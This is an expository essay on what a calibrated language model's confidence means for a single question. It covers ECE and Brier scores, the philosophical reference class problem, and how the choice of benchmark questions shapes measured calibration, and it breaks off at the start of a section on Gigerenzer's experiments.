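# What a Calibrated Model's Probability Means for a Single Question

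## What a calibration score says and what it leaves open

Calibration is the agreement between the probabilities a forecaster gives and how often the events happen. Weather forecasters used the idea long before computer scientists did. Dawid's *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) defines a forecaster as well calibrated if, in the long run, 30 percent of the events given a 30 percent chance happen, and likewise for every other percentage.

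Researchers now apply the same test to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A model can give an answer a number between 0 and 1, called its *confidence*. Anyone with a list of questions and their correct answers can check these numbers. The model is calibrated on that list if about 80% of its answers with confidence 0.8 are right, about 60% of those with confidence 0.6 are right, and so on.

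Calibration is a property of a collection of answers, but a user usually has only one to judge. The user asks whether two medicines interact, gets an answer with "90%" beside it, and wants to know how far to trust it. It isn't obvious how much calibration implies about that single answer, and this difficulty already appears in the definitions of calibration.

### Calibration and its scores

Take a population of cases. Each case $x$ has an outcome $y$, which is 1 if the thing in question holds and 0 if it doesn't: it rains or it stays dry, the answer is right or wrong. A *predictor* is a function $p$ that assigns to every case a number $p(x)$ between 0 and 1. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, a survey of the theory, call a predictor perfectly calibrated if

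$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \mid p(x)=v\,]=v$$

for every value $v$ that the predictor uses. In words: gather all the cases that get the number $v$ and average their outcomes. Since outcomes are 0 or 1, the average is just the fraction of ones, and that fraction has to equal $v$. For a language model the population consists of questions, each with some relative frequency, and a test set is a sample from it. An individual case enters the formula only as a member of the group that shares its number.

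Real predictors miss by some amount, and the usual measure of the miss is the *expected calibration error*, or ECE:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\mathbb{E}\,\bigl|\,\mathbb{E}[\,y\mid p(x)\,]-p(x)\,\bigr|$$

On a finite test set many exact confidence values turn up only a few times, so evaluators sort the $N$ answers into bins of similar confidence (ten is a common choice) and compute

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{b}\frac{|S_b|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(S_b)-\mathrm{conf}(S_b)\bigr|$$

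where $S_b$ is the set of answers in bin $b$, $\mathrm{acc}(S_b)$ the fraction of them that are correct and $\mathrm{conf}(S_b)$ their average confidence. A bin of 50 answers with average confidence 0.85, of which 40 are correct, has a gap of 0.05. Some evaluators square the gaps, average them and take the root. Scale AI, for example, publishes a root-mean-square calibration error for models that sit Humanity's Last Exam, a fixed set of 2,500 hard questions.

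A *reliability diagram* shows the same information without compressing it into one number. It plots a point $(\mathrm{conf}(S_b),\,\mathrm{acc}(S_b))$ for each bin. A perfectly calibrated predictor puts every point on the diagonal, and points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence. Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau published an early table of this kind in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). It covers 85 rain forecasts, and rain followed only half of those that gave a probability of 80% or more. Rain was more frequent after higher forecasts, but the forecaster's probabilities needed adjusting.

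The same article introduced what everyone now calls the *Brier score*. In its common modern form it is the mean squared distance between forecast and outcome:

$$\mathrm{BS}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(p(x_i)-y_i\bigr)^2$$

Zero is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and a predictor that always gives 0.5 scores 0.25. (Brier's original formula also adds the squared error for the opposite outcome, so it runs from 0 to 2.)

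A tiny change in a model's predictions can greatly change its ECE, which matters when reading a leaderboard. Gopalan and Hu take two equally frequent cases, one whose outcome is always 0 and one whose outcome is always 1. A predictor that gives both 0.5 has an ECE of zero. If it instead gives 0.499 to the first and 0.501 to the second, its ECE jumps to 0.499, because each prediction is now compared only with the outcome of its own case. Binning doesn't reliably help. An odd number of equal-width bins puts both cases in the middle bin, where their errors cancel, but an even number puts a bin edge at 0.5, which separates the cases and brings the error back.

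### Where a language model's number comes from

A thermometer has one reading. A language model has several candidates for "its confidence", and evaluators use at least four.

A model writes by computing a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), so an evaluator can read off the probability of the tokens that make up the answer. The evaluator can also ask the model to give a number along with its answer. In a third method, from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) showed a model a question and an answer it had produced earlier, asked whether the answer was true or false, and took the probability of the token for "true", which they named P(True). The last method is to ask the same question many times, with some randomness in the sampling, and count how often the same answer comes back.

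Developers can also train a model to predict its own accuracy, but the training may teach it something else. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, trained ten models this way on factual multiple-choice questions. On questions close to the training data, the models' confidence followed their true accuracy. On other questions, it followed how concentrated each model's answers were, and a model can consistently give the same wrong answer.

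Different methods of getting a probability from a model can give widely different results. In *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023), Tian, Manning and colleagues found that chatbots' stated numbers were typically better calibrated than their token probabilities, often with about half the ECE. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026), Kim and Kang showed that this comparison depends heavily on procedure. Across five models and four sets of questions, they held each answer and its stated confidence fixed and changed only the text that came before the answer when they read the token probability. The token probability averaged 0.149 when the answer followed a bare question and 0.732 when it followed the prompt that had originally produced it. This change reversed which method had the lower ECE in 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set. A calibration result therefore applies to a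 model and a particular method of getting the probability, and a user who sees "90%" on a screen should want to know which method the developer tested.

### True statements and correct answers

A language model's probability can also refer to any of three things that are easy to confuse: the probability that a given statement is true, that the model's answer is correct, or that the model will get the question right when it tries.

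A model's confidence in its true-or-false answers can be calibrated even when the probabilities it assigns to the statements are not. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.8 to 100 statements, of which 90 are true, and 0.2 to another 100, of which 30 are true. Its probabilities are too low by 0.1 in each group. Now suppose it answers "true" or "false" for each statement, choosing whichever it considers more probable. Its confidence in every answer is 0.8. It gets 90 of its 100 "true" answers and 70 of its 100 "false" answers right, so 160 of the 200 answers, or exactly 80%, are correct. Its confidence in its answers is perfectly calibrated because the errors in the two groups cancel when the answers are pooled.

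The probability that a model will answer a question correctly is different from the probability that a particular answer is correct. Kadavath and colleagues treat the first as a question about the model and the second as a question about the world. They trained a separate predictor for the first, called P(IK), for "I know", using the fraction correct among 30 sampled answers to each training question as the target. A footnote credits Owain Evans with an example of how odd this number can be. If a model is asked for a composite integer between 1 and 100 and picks at random, it will be right about three times in four, so 0.75 is a fair probability before it answers. If it then answers 91, whether it is right depends on whether 91 is composite (it is, 7 times 13), not on how often its other picks would be right.

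*CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) builds this distinction into the training of models that write out long reasoning before answering. The model states its confidence once before reasoning and again afterwards. Training compares the first number with the model's success rate over many attempts at the question, and the second with whether the particular answer was right. Both numbers can be calibrated and still differ, because the model can draw on its written reasoning only when it gives the second.

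### One hundred questions, two predictors

Confidence here means the estimated probability that the model's answer is correct. A model has answered 100 questions, 70 correctly. We treat these 100 questions as the whole population, so there is no sampling error. Two predictors each assign a confidence to every answer.

| Predictor | Confidence | Answers | Correct | Fraction correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
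| A | 0.7 | 100 | 70 | 0.7 |
| B | 0.9 | 60 | 54 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.4 | 40 | 16 | 0.4 |

A and B are both perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero and every point on their reliability diagrams on the diagonal. Yet their probabilities differ on all 100 answers. Where A gives 0.7, B gives 0.9 or 0.4.

The two probabilities are consistent because they are averages over different sets. A's 0.7 is the fraction correct among all 100 answers, and B's 0.9 is the fraction correct among 60 of them. The fraction correct among the other 40 is 0.4, which gives 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.7 overall. Gopalan and Hu make the same point about weather. One calibrated forecaster can put the chance of rain tomorrow at 60% and another at 30%, since each percentage is an average over that forecaster's own set of days. Statisticians call the set over which one counts a *reference class*. Choosing the right one for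 a single case is a separate problem that calibration doesn't solve, because calibration only concerns the frequencies within the classes that the predictor's own numbers create.

A can be calibrated without knowing anything about any individual question, because always giving the overall success rate is calibrated on any population. The only value in use is $v=\mathbb{E}[y]$, so the group that shares it is everybody, and the average outcome over everybody is $\mathbb{E}[y]$ by definition. *A Bayesian View of Assessing Uncertainty and Comparing Expert Opinion* (DeGroot, 1987) describes two extreme experts who are both well calibrated: a "perfect" forecaster who gives only 0 and 1 and is never wrong, and a "useless" one who repeats back the probability you already had.

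A constant forecaster also shows that a calibration score can improve for reasons unrelated to confidence. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* that a model with accuracy $a$ that attaches the same confidence $q$ to every answer has an ECE of $|a-q|$. If two models both put 0.9 on every answer, one that is right 70% of the time gets an ECE of 0.2, and one that is right 85% of the time gets 0.05. Neither score helps a user decide which answers to doubt. Yang and colleagues compared pairs of real models and often found that the model with the better raw score no longer scored better once they controlled for accuracy.

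The Brier score does separate A from B. A scores 0.21 and B scores 0.15. The reason is an old decomposition, which Foster and Hart (2023), in *Calibeating*, write as

$$\mathrm{BS}=K+R$$

The *calibration score* $K$ is the average squared gap between each forecast and the frequency in its group. The *refinement score* $R$ is the average variance of outcomes within the groups. Here $K$ is zero for both predictors, so the whole score is refinement. A has a single group with variance 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. B has two groups, with a weighted average variance of 0.6 × 0.09 + 0.4 × 0.24 = 0.15. B's average is lower because it sorts the answers into groups with more similar outcomes, and any knowledge about the questions shows up in that sorting. *Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) proves that the same split holds for every *proper* scoring rule, meaning one under which a forecaster's best report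 is the true probability.

The sorting is useful in practice. Suppose checking an answer by hand costs $1 and acting on a wrong answer costs $5, so that checking is worthwhile whenever confidence is below 0.8. Someone who relies on A checks all 100 answers, which costs $100. Someone who relies on B checks 40 and trusts 60, of which 6 are wrong, for a total cost of $40 + $30 = $70. Calibration is useful to both users. Gopalan and Hu prove that if a calibrated number is all you have, no policy does better on average than treating it as the true probability. But this guarantee covers only the total cost over all the questions.

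Suppose B rates its answer to question 17 at 0.9 and its answer to question 83 at 0.4, and both answers are correct. A new predictor that swaps these two ratings and keeps the other 98 still has 54 correct out of 60 at 0.9 and 16 correct out of 40 at 0.4, so its ECE is still zero and its Brier score is still 0.15. A stronger requirement, such as calibration within many overlapping groups of questions, might distinguish the two predictors, but none of the scores above can. A user who asks only question 17 would see 0.9 from one predictor and 0.4 from the other, even though their test results are identical. This leaves open what the user learns about question 17 from seeing 0.9.

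## The reference class problem

Predictor B puts question 17 in a group where 90% of the answers are correct, and the predictor with the swapped ratings puts it in a group where 40% are correct. Both figures are accurate, so anyone who wants a single number for question 17 has to decide which group to use. Philosophers call this the *reference class problem* and were debating it long before language models existed.

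The logician John Venn described the reference class problem in *The Logic of Chance*, first published in 1866. Every person or event has indefinitely many properties, so it belongs to indefinitely many classes, and an outcome can be common in one class and rare in another. Venn imagines a John Smith who is English, has tuberculosis and is thinking of moving to Madeira. Suppose living there harms nine in ten English people but helps nine in ten people with tuberculosis. Both statistics apply to Smith, and they lead to opposite advice.

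Hans Reichenbach stated the problem in its modern form in *The Theory of Probability* (1949). To find the probability of an individual event, we have to put the event into a class, but it fits into many classes, and they give different probabilities. This was awkward for Reichenbach, who held that probabilities are frequencies.

Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale*, give a formal version. Let $F(e)=1$ if case $e$ has the property of interest and 0 if it doesn't. The problem arises for $e$ when it belongs to two classes $S$ and $T$ such that

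$$S\not\subset T,\qquad T\not\subset S,\qquad \Pr[F=1\mid S]\neq\Pr[F=1\mid T].$$

The two groups that contain question 17 satisfy this condition, since they share no other member. The definition leaves out nested classes, such as B's 60 answers inside A's 100, because in those cases we have an obvious reason to prefer the smaller class.

Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the main alternatives to the frequency theory of probability also have versions of the problem. The classical theory counts equally possible cases, so its answer depends on how we divide up the possibilities. In logical theories, a probability depends on the body of evidence, and in propensity theories it depends on the type of set-up. If a probability is a *credence*, a person's degree of belief, we still have to ask which frequencies should guide it. *Reference Class Problem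 and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) makes the same point. A theory that permits any credences obeying the probability axioms avoids the problem, but Hájek objects that it leaves unclear why probabilities should guide decisions.

Hájek also asks whether a case has any single probability if the number changes with the description. He separates this metaphysical question from the epistemological question of which of the available numbers a person should rely on.

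### Alfred at the rodeo

In 1977 the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen described a rodeo at which many spectators got in without paying. The organisers know the numbers but have no evidence about any particular spectator. Cohen asked whether a court may hold a spectator liable on the numbers alone. Bolinger, in *The rational impermissibility of accepting (some) racial generalizations*, argues that it may not, even if 95% of the crowd didn't pay, because it would risk wronging someone who did.

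In a later version, which Roth and Tolbert quote from Bolinger, the probability itself is unclear. Of everyone at the rodeo, 99% didn't pay. Among the former boy scouts there, only 10% didn't pay, and among the Canadians, 33% didn't. Alfred is a Canadian former boy scout, and the problem is to say how likely it is that he didn't pay.

We can set aside the 99% because we know something more specific about Alfred. But the scouts and the Canadians overlap, neither group contains the other, and we have no statistics for people who belong to both. We can't work out the frequency for that overlap from the frequencies for the two groups. For example, suppose 1,000 people in a crowd of 100,000 paid, and the crowd includes 100 former scouts and 30 Canadians, with five people who are both. The table shows two ways the payments could have been distributed.

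| Group | People | Paid, version 1 | Paid, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scouts who aren't Canadian | 95 | 85 | 90 |
| Canadians who aren't scouts | 25 | 15 | 20 |
| Canadian scouts | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| All scouts | 100 | 90 | 90 |
| All Canadians | 30 | 20 | 20 |

In both versions, 10% of the scouts and 33% of the Canadians didn't pay, but every Canadian scout paid in version 1 and none did in version 2. So even if we know the exact rates for scouts and for Canadians, the rate for Canadian scouts could be anything from 0% to 100%.

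### Rules for choosing a class

Reichenbach's rule was to use the narrowest class for which we can compile reliable statistics. This works well for nested classes. If all we knew about Alfred was that he had been a scout, we would use the scouts' 10% and ignore the 99%. Narrower classes also tend to give more accurate predictions, if we know their frequencies. B got a better Brier score than A by splitting A's single class in two.

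The proviso is hard to apply because every property we add to the description leaves fewer cases to count, which makes the estimated frequency less precise. A frequency of 0.9 has a standard error of about 0.01 if it comes from a random sample of 1,000 cases, and about 0.1 if it comes from 10. Reichenbach's rule doesn't specify how much precision to give up for a closer match.

The narrowest reference class contains only the case itself. Its frequency is either 0 or 1, and we can't find out which without learning the outcome. When a model gives its confidence to many decimal places, few answers share exactly the same value, so classes based on exact confidence are nearly this narrow. This is why evaluators group answers with similar confidence into bins.

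Buchholz (2023), in *The Deep Neural Network Approach to the Reference Class Problem*, recounts the case of Charles Shonubi, whom officers caught at New York's JFK airport in 1991 with more than 400 grams of heroin. Shonubi had made at least seven earlier smuggling trips, and his prison sentence depended on the total amount he had carried. The court first multiplied the amount from his last trip by eight, which made that trip a reference class of one. A higher court threw out the sentence because the estimate lacked "specific evidence". The next estimate used the amounts found on 117 other Nigerian smugglers caught at JFK over the same period. Critics asked why the class shouldn't be all smugglers at JFK, or Nigerian smugglers at any airport. It could also have been toll collectors, since Shonubi worked as one on the George Washington Bridge.

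For Alfred, the rule doesn't even identify a narrowest class with statistics. Counting properties doesn't help either because, as Hájek points out, two classes defined by the same number of properties aren't necessarily equally narrow. Reichenbach knew that the frequencies in two classes don't determine the frequency in their overlap, and advised collecting more cases from the overlap. This helps when there are more cases to collect, but Alfred is the only Canadian former scout at the rodeo.

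A narrow class can also mislead. *From Statistical Knowledge Bases to Degrees of Belief* (Bacchus, Halpern and colleagues, 1996) gives the example of Eric, a patient with jaundice, where 80% of jaundiced patients have hepatitis. Another class consists of Eric and all the jaundiced patients who don't have hepatitis. It is narrower than the class of jaundiced patients and may be large enough for excellent statistics, but its hepatitis rate is about 0%. Banning classes defined with "or" would exclude it, but would also exclude some useful classes. The paper mentions Tay-Sachs, an inherited disease for which a doctor might have only one figure covering two populations together.

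Wesley Salmon tried to say which properties should count. In Salmon's account from 1971, a property $C$ is *statistically relevant* to an outcome $B$ within a class $A$ if

$$P(B\mid A,C)\neq P(B\mid A).$$

We should divide the class by every relevant property and no others. A class that no relevant property divides further is *homogeneous*, and Salmon's rule is to use the broadest homogeneous class that contains the case. If shirt colour makes no difference to who paid, we shouldn't divide the scouts by it, because that would discard data for no benefit.

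Salmon's rule handles some cases well. The historian John Hope Franklin was one of very few Black members of the Cosmos Club in Washington, where most of the attendants were Black. A woman handed him a coat check and told him to fetch her coat. All the attendants wore uniforms, and Franklin wasn't wearing one. Clothing was relevant to whether a man was an attendant, so the class of Black men at the club wasn't homogeneous, and the woman had the information she needed to divide it.

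But homogeneity is hard to establish. Its strict form requires that no further division of the class would change the frequency, and Roth and Tolbert note that nobody can verify this with finite data. Salmon also allowed a weaker form that covers only the properties we know to be relevant. For Alfred, those are scouting and nationality, so we would need statistics on Canadian scouts, which we don't have. The same lack of data arises whenever many properties matter. Twenty relevant yes-or-no properties divide a population into more than a million classes, most of which will be empty or nearly empty in an ordinary data set.

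Henry Kyburg, who worked on the problem from the early 1960s, gave each class an interval for its frequency, to allow for imperfect statistics. Bacchus and colleagues explain that, in his system, a narrower class takes precedence over a broader one when their intervals conflict, meaning that neither interval contains the other. If one interval lies inside the other, we use the tighter one, even if it comes from the broader class. Suppose we know that between 70% and 80% of birds chirp, but only that between 0% and 99% of magpies do. For a particular magpie, Reichenbach's rule would give the nearly useless magpie interval, while Kyburg's rules give 70% to 80%, since we have no evidence that magpies differ from other birds.

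In *Semantics for Probabilistic Inference*, written in the early 1990s and put online in 2013, Kyburg gives two more grounds for preferring one set of statistics to another: it takes account of a known prior distribution, or it rests on more data. When none of these grounds applies, his system gives no useful answer. Bacchus and colleagues use the example of Fred, who has high cholesterol and smokes heavily. If we know only that 15% of people with high cholesterol develop heart disease, Kyburg's system gives Fred a probability of 0.15. If we then learn that 9% of heavy smokers develop heart disease, the answer becomes the interval from 0 to 1, because neither class lies inside the other. In *A Modification to Evidential Probability*, also written in the early 1990s and put online in 2013, Murtezaoğlu and Kyburg acknowledge that conflicts like this had been a problem for the system and propose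 a change that would give tighter intervals.

Bacchus and colleagues think it is better to combine the conflicting frequencies. They consider every possible state of the world that fits what we know, treat all of them as equally likely, and take the fraction in which the statement is true. This can produce a number when Kyburg's system can't, but it relies on the assumption that the states are equally likely, which doesn't come from the statistics.

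The choice of assumption can matter enormously. A plain average of Alfred's two frequencies gives a 22% chance that he didn't pay. Now suppose instead that scouting and nationality are independent among the people who paid, and also among the people who didn't. The odds that a spectator didn't pay are 99 to 1 for the whole crowd, 1 to 9 for scouts and 1 to 2 for Canadians. By Bayes's rule, Alfred's odds are

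$$\frac{(1/9)\times(1/2)}{99}=\frac{1}{1782},$$

or a probability of about 0.06%. The result is so low because being a scout and being Canadian are each strong evidence of having paid, compared with the crowd as a whole, and independence lets us count both in full. Nothing in the statistics favours this assumption over the average, or over either version in the table.

### Conditional probability as the basic notion

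Hájek's answer to the metaphysical question is that probability always relates two things. He takes conditional probability as basic, whereas textbooks usually start with the plain probability $P(A)$ and define the probability of $A$ given $B$ as $P(A\cap B)/P(B)$. The probability that Alfred didn't pay is 0.99 given that he was at the rodeo, 0.1 given that he was a scout there and 0.33 given that he was a Canadian there. These numbers don't contradict each other, just as a passenger can be at rest relative to a train and moving at 100 kilometres an hour relative to the ground. Looking for the one correct class is a mistake because it means assuming that the probability that Alfred didn't pay is independent of how he is described.

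This also works for question 17, whose answer has a 0.9 chance of being correct given that it belongs to the first group and a 0.4 chance given that it belongs to the second. Both statements are true, but a user still has to decide which one to act on. In the earlier example, checking an answer was worthwhile whenever confidence was below 0.8, so the user would trust this answer at 0.9 but check it at 0.4. Hájek concedes that this epistemological problem remains.

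An old reply is that we should condition on everything we know, which Rudolf Carnap called the requirement of total evidence. This principle is hard to object to, since ignoring relevant information was the mistake at the Cosmos Club. But everything we know about Alfred, taken together, probably fits no one else. We can write down the conditional probability we want, but we have no frequency to estimate it from, so we have to use a model or a prior judgment, and two reasonable people could choose different ones.

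### Do neural networks choose the right class?

Buchholz argues that deep neural networks, the programs behind modern image recognition and language models, can sometimes overcome the problem. On this account, the right class for a case is one that leads to accurate predictions about new cases. In classical statistics, a model that uses many properties tends to *overfit*, meaning that it learns accidents of its sample and predicts new data badly. A model that uses few properties avoids this but leaves out relevant information. Choosing between them is the same as Reichenbach's choice between narrow classes and reliable ones.

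Large networks often escape this trade-off. They can fit their training data perfectly and still predict new data well. Buchholz connects this to the old criteria. A network that receives thousands of features for each case starts from a very narrow class, and a large data set provides reliability. Training reduces the network's errors as far as possible, so the network should end up using every relevant feature. The usual training method also favours simple solutions, with small or zero weights on features that don't help. Buchholz argues that these two tendencies together select the relevant features and no others, which is roughly what Salmon wanted.

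Buchholz limits the claim to settings with a great deal of data and many features per case, and lists ways it can fail even there. Training may stop short of the best available solution, and slight changes to an input can fool some networks. Accurate predictions also don't seem enough to show that a network uses "all and only" the relevant features. A preference for small weights doesn't guarantee that every irrelevant feature gets a weight of zero, and when two features carry nearly the same information, a network could rely on either.

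Roth and Tolbert reject the argument because equally accurate networks often give different predictions for the same individual, which shouldn't happen if training reliably found the right class for each person. Accuracy is an average over many cases, so it can't rule out such disagreement. Two networks that each get 90 of 100 yes-or-no cases right can disagree on as many as 20 of them if they make their mistakes on different cases.

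Buchholz could accept this, since the paper requires only a well-justified class, which may not be the correct one. On that reading, a network is a good way to make predictions when there is plenty of data, and its record on new cases is a reason to rely on it. But if a second network with an equally good record gave a different probability for Alfred, that probability would be just as well justified.

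## How the choice of test questions fixes what a language model's confidence means

Anyone who wants a probability for Alfred has to pick a reference class and defend the choice. When a language model is described as calibrated, the reference class is the set of test questions, which an evaluator has already picked. "80% of the answers with confidence 0.8 are right" means that 80% of such answers to those questions are right.

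Researchers sometimes deliberately adjust a model's confidence to fit a test set. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) does this with 1,000 multiple-choice questions adapted from SimpleQA, OpenAI's collection of short factual questions. The method, temperature scaling, divides the model's raw scores for the options by a constant before turning them into probabilities. A constant above 1 makes the confidences more moderate, and a constant below 1 makes them more extreme. The researchers chose the constant that gave the lowest calibration error on the 1,000 questions. After this adjustment, a confidence of 0.8 means roughly "right 80% of the time on questions like these". A thousand easier questions would probably have led to a different constant, and so to a different confidence for the same answer.

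### The same confidence in two subjects

Suppose a model gives every history and chemistry answer a confidence of 0.8, and gets 95% of the history questions and 65% of the chemistry questions right. On a test with 500 questions from each subject, it answers 475 + 325 = 800 of the 1,000 correctly, so it is perfectly calibrated on this test.

Now suppose that four fifths of users' questions are about chemistry. Out of 1,000 questions, the model gets 190 of the 200 in history and 520 of the 800 in chemistry right, or 71% overall. The model hasn't changed, but its calibration error has risen from zero to 0.09. If history makes up a share $w$ of the questions, the fraction correct is $0.65+0.30\,w$, which ranges from 65% to 95% and equals 80% only when the two subjects are equally common.

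With more subjects and more confidence values, the fraction correct at confidence $v$ is

$$a(v)=\sum_s w_s(v)\,a_s(v),$$

where $a_s(v)$ is the fraction correct in subject $s$ and $w_s(v)$ is that subject's share of the answers with confidence $v$. The weights come from whoever chose the questions. An evaluator who publishes only $a(v)$ has already fixed them for everyone. If the evaluator also publishes each $a_s(v)$, readers can put in their own weights, and a chemist would use 65%.

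The proportions of history and chemistry questions stop mattering if the model gives 0.95 in history and 0.65 in chemistry, because each confidence value is then used for only one subject. Some training methods are designed to produce this kind of calibration within groups. But history questions also vary, from easy dates to obscure treaties, so the same problem can recur within the subject.

### Measurements from 2026

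In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models released in 2024 and 2025 to state their confidence on six sets of questions. On average the models gave 88% confidence and got 79% right, which suggests that language models are overconfident, but the results vary between sets. The table shows four of the models on logic puzzles from the LSAT (the American law school entrance test), reading questions from the SAT (a college entrance test) and true-or-false trivia from BoolQ. Each cell gives the average confidence, then the percentage correct.

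| Model | LSAT logic | SAT reading | BoolQ trivia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 71 / 45 | 83 / 99 | 92 / 84 |
| GPT-4o | 86 / 36 | 79 / 93 | 93 / 85 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98 / 97 | 93 / 99 | 99 / 85 |
| GPT-o3 | 82 / 97 | 76 / 98 | 83 / 86 |

Claude Sonnet 4 was 26 points overconfident on the logic puzzles and 16 points underconfident on the reading questions. Mixing the two sets in different proportions can produce almost any result in between. In a test with 38% logic puzzles and 62% reading questions, its average confidence and accuracy would both be about 78%, and someone who looked only at the averages would see no bias. GPT-o3 was underconfident on all three sets, so changing the questions doesn't reverse the result for every model. The logic results are less precise than the others because only 86 puzzles remained after the researchers removed questions that at least one model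 hadn't answered in a usable form.

In HaluEval, another of the six sets, the models rated answers that the researchers supplied. About half of these answers were deliberately false, and 52% were true in the final set. Claude Sonnet 4's confidence in the answers averaged 96%, while GPT-o3's averaged 54%. The test makers chose the share of true answers, and Claude Sonnet 4's average would have looked about right in a set where nearly every answer was true.

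Across the sets, the models tended to be overconfident where they did badly and underconfident where they did well. Psychologists had found the same pattern in people and called it the *hard-easy effect*. Michael and colleagues note that the simplest explanation is statistical. Overconfidence is confidence minus accuracy, so if confidence varies less than accuracy from one set to another, overconfidence must rise as accuracy falls.

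If researchers also measure difficulty by accuracy, they are comparing accuracy with a quantity that already contains it. The team avoided this problem with LifeEval, a new set of questions whose difficulty they could calculate in advance. A typical question describes an American man who has reached 25 and asks the model to guess his age at death and give the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Each question specifies a reference class, people of a given sex who have reached a given age, so the team could calculate the correct probability from government life tables.

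When a guess had to be within one year, the models' average confidence was 34%, but the true probability was about 10%. When it had to be within 20 years, their average confidence was 80%, but the true probability was 92%. So the models were overconfident or underconfident on the same kind of question, depending on the margin the researchers allowed. Some models had probably seen the life tables in training, but the effect remained when the researchers left out responses that showed signs of this.

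Michael and colleagues calculated how fast each model's overconfidence rose with question difficulty, and the slopes varied widely. A slope of 1 means roughly that confidence doesn't respond to difficulty, and a slope of 0 means that it adjusts fully. Claude Haiku 3 had a slope of 0.996, so its average overconfidence depended almost entirely on how hard the test questions were. The five models marketed as reasoning models averaged 0.17, so calibration results for models like these should depend less on question difficulty.

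In *Confidence Bench* (2026), ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues tested fifteen models three times each on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. They wrote 50 questions of each kind: spatial puzzles, exact calculations, recall of particular words in well-known books, and questions that nobody could answer without having been there, such as the colour of a kiosk on a Madrid street corner on a certain day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best (lowest) Brier scores, at 0.103. Five models scored worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random with 25% confidence.

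Here too the direction of the error depended on the type of question. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the worst scorer at 0.367, was severely overconfident on the spatial and word questions but slightly underconfident on the unanswerable ones. Stronger models often gave 25% confidence on the unanswerable questions, as if they were guessing among four equal options, but were right more often than that. The wrong options may have been less plausible than the right one. A guess is right a quarter of the time only if all four are equally plausible, which depends on how well the question writer makes up the wrong ones.

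An overall result can also hide errors within topics. Brom and Weigang (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, audited *typed decision models*, which choose among options supplied by a program instead of writing text, and give each option a probability. In one test, the model had to pick what a voice assistant's user wanted from five options. After temperature scaling, a multilingual model called Laya had a calibration error of only 0.045 on the Portuguese requests. Within topics, the median error was 0.142, and for requests about dates and times it was 0.312.

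Part of this difference comes from small samples. Brom and Weigang included topics with as few as 30 requests and sorted each topic's requests into 15 bins. A bin with two answers at confidence 0.7 can have none, one or both correct, so its accuracy differs from its confidence by at least 0.2 even if the model is perfectly calibrated. The true errors within topics are therefore probably smaller than the measured ones. They could still be well above the overall figure of 0.045, because overconfidence in some topics cancels underconfidence in others.

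Their audit also covered Jev, a commercial model of the same type. They used English requests to find a confidence threshold above which at least 95% of Jev's answers should be right. Answers above the same threshold reached 95% accuracy in only 8 of 51 other language settings. Brom and Weigang also describe two earlier evaluations of Jev. One used 37 data sets and found the model well calibrated, while the other used an artificial benchmark and found it consistently underconfident. Both findings could be correct, because the evaluations used different questions.

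### Questions kept because models failed them

Test makers often prefer hard questions, because a test that every model passes can't rank the models. One way to find them is to try candidate questions on existing models and favour the ones the models get wrong. SimpleQA and Humanity's Last Exam both used this method to some extent. Choosing questions this way can make a calibrated model look overconfident.

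Suppose a new model answers 1,000 candidate questions, each with a confidence of 0.8, and gets 800 right. The test makers try the same questions on an older model and keep those it fails. The older model fails 80 of the 800 questions that the new model gets right, and 120 of the 200 that the new model gets wrong. On the finished test of 200 questions, the new model still has a confidence of 0.8 in each answer, but it gets only 80 right, an accuracy of 40%.

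In general, take the questions to which a calibrated model gives confidence $v$. Let $k_1$ be the fraction that the test makers keep among those it gets right, and $k_0$ the fraction they keep among those it gets wrong. Its accuracy on the kept questions is

$$\frac{v\,k_1}{v\,k_1+(1-v)\,k_0}.$$

This equals $v$ only if $k_1=k_0$ (leaving aside confidences of exactly 0 or 1). In the example, $k_1$ is 0.1 and $k_0$ is 0.6. If the two models' mistakes were unrelated, the older model would fail the same share of both groups and the new model would stay calibrated. So the distortion depends on how many mistakes the tested model shares with the models that screened the questions, and it is most severe for the screening models themselves.

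Screening out the questions a model answers correctly also raises the share of faulty ones. Suppose 20 of 1,000 candidate questions have a wrong answer in the key, and the model gets 80% of the other 980 right. It fails 196 of the sound questions and, if it never gives the key's wrong answer, all 20 faulty ones. Faulty questions then rise from 2% of the candidates to about 9% of the questions that remain. A better model will answer more of the sound questions correctly, but its correct answers to the faulty ones will still be marked wrong.

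A large calibration error on a test of hard questions, such as SimpleQA, shouldn't be read as an estimate of how overconfident the model is on ordinary questions. A confidence scale fitted to SimpleQA will probably be too low for easier questions.

### Gigerenzer's experiments on German cities

Psychologists had this argument about people decades earlier. By the 1980s, many experiments had shown that people are overconfident about general knowledge, and that warnings and prize money hardly help. In *Probabilistic Mental Models*, Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991) suspected that the choice of questions produced this result.

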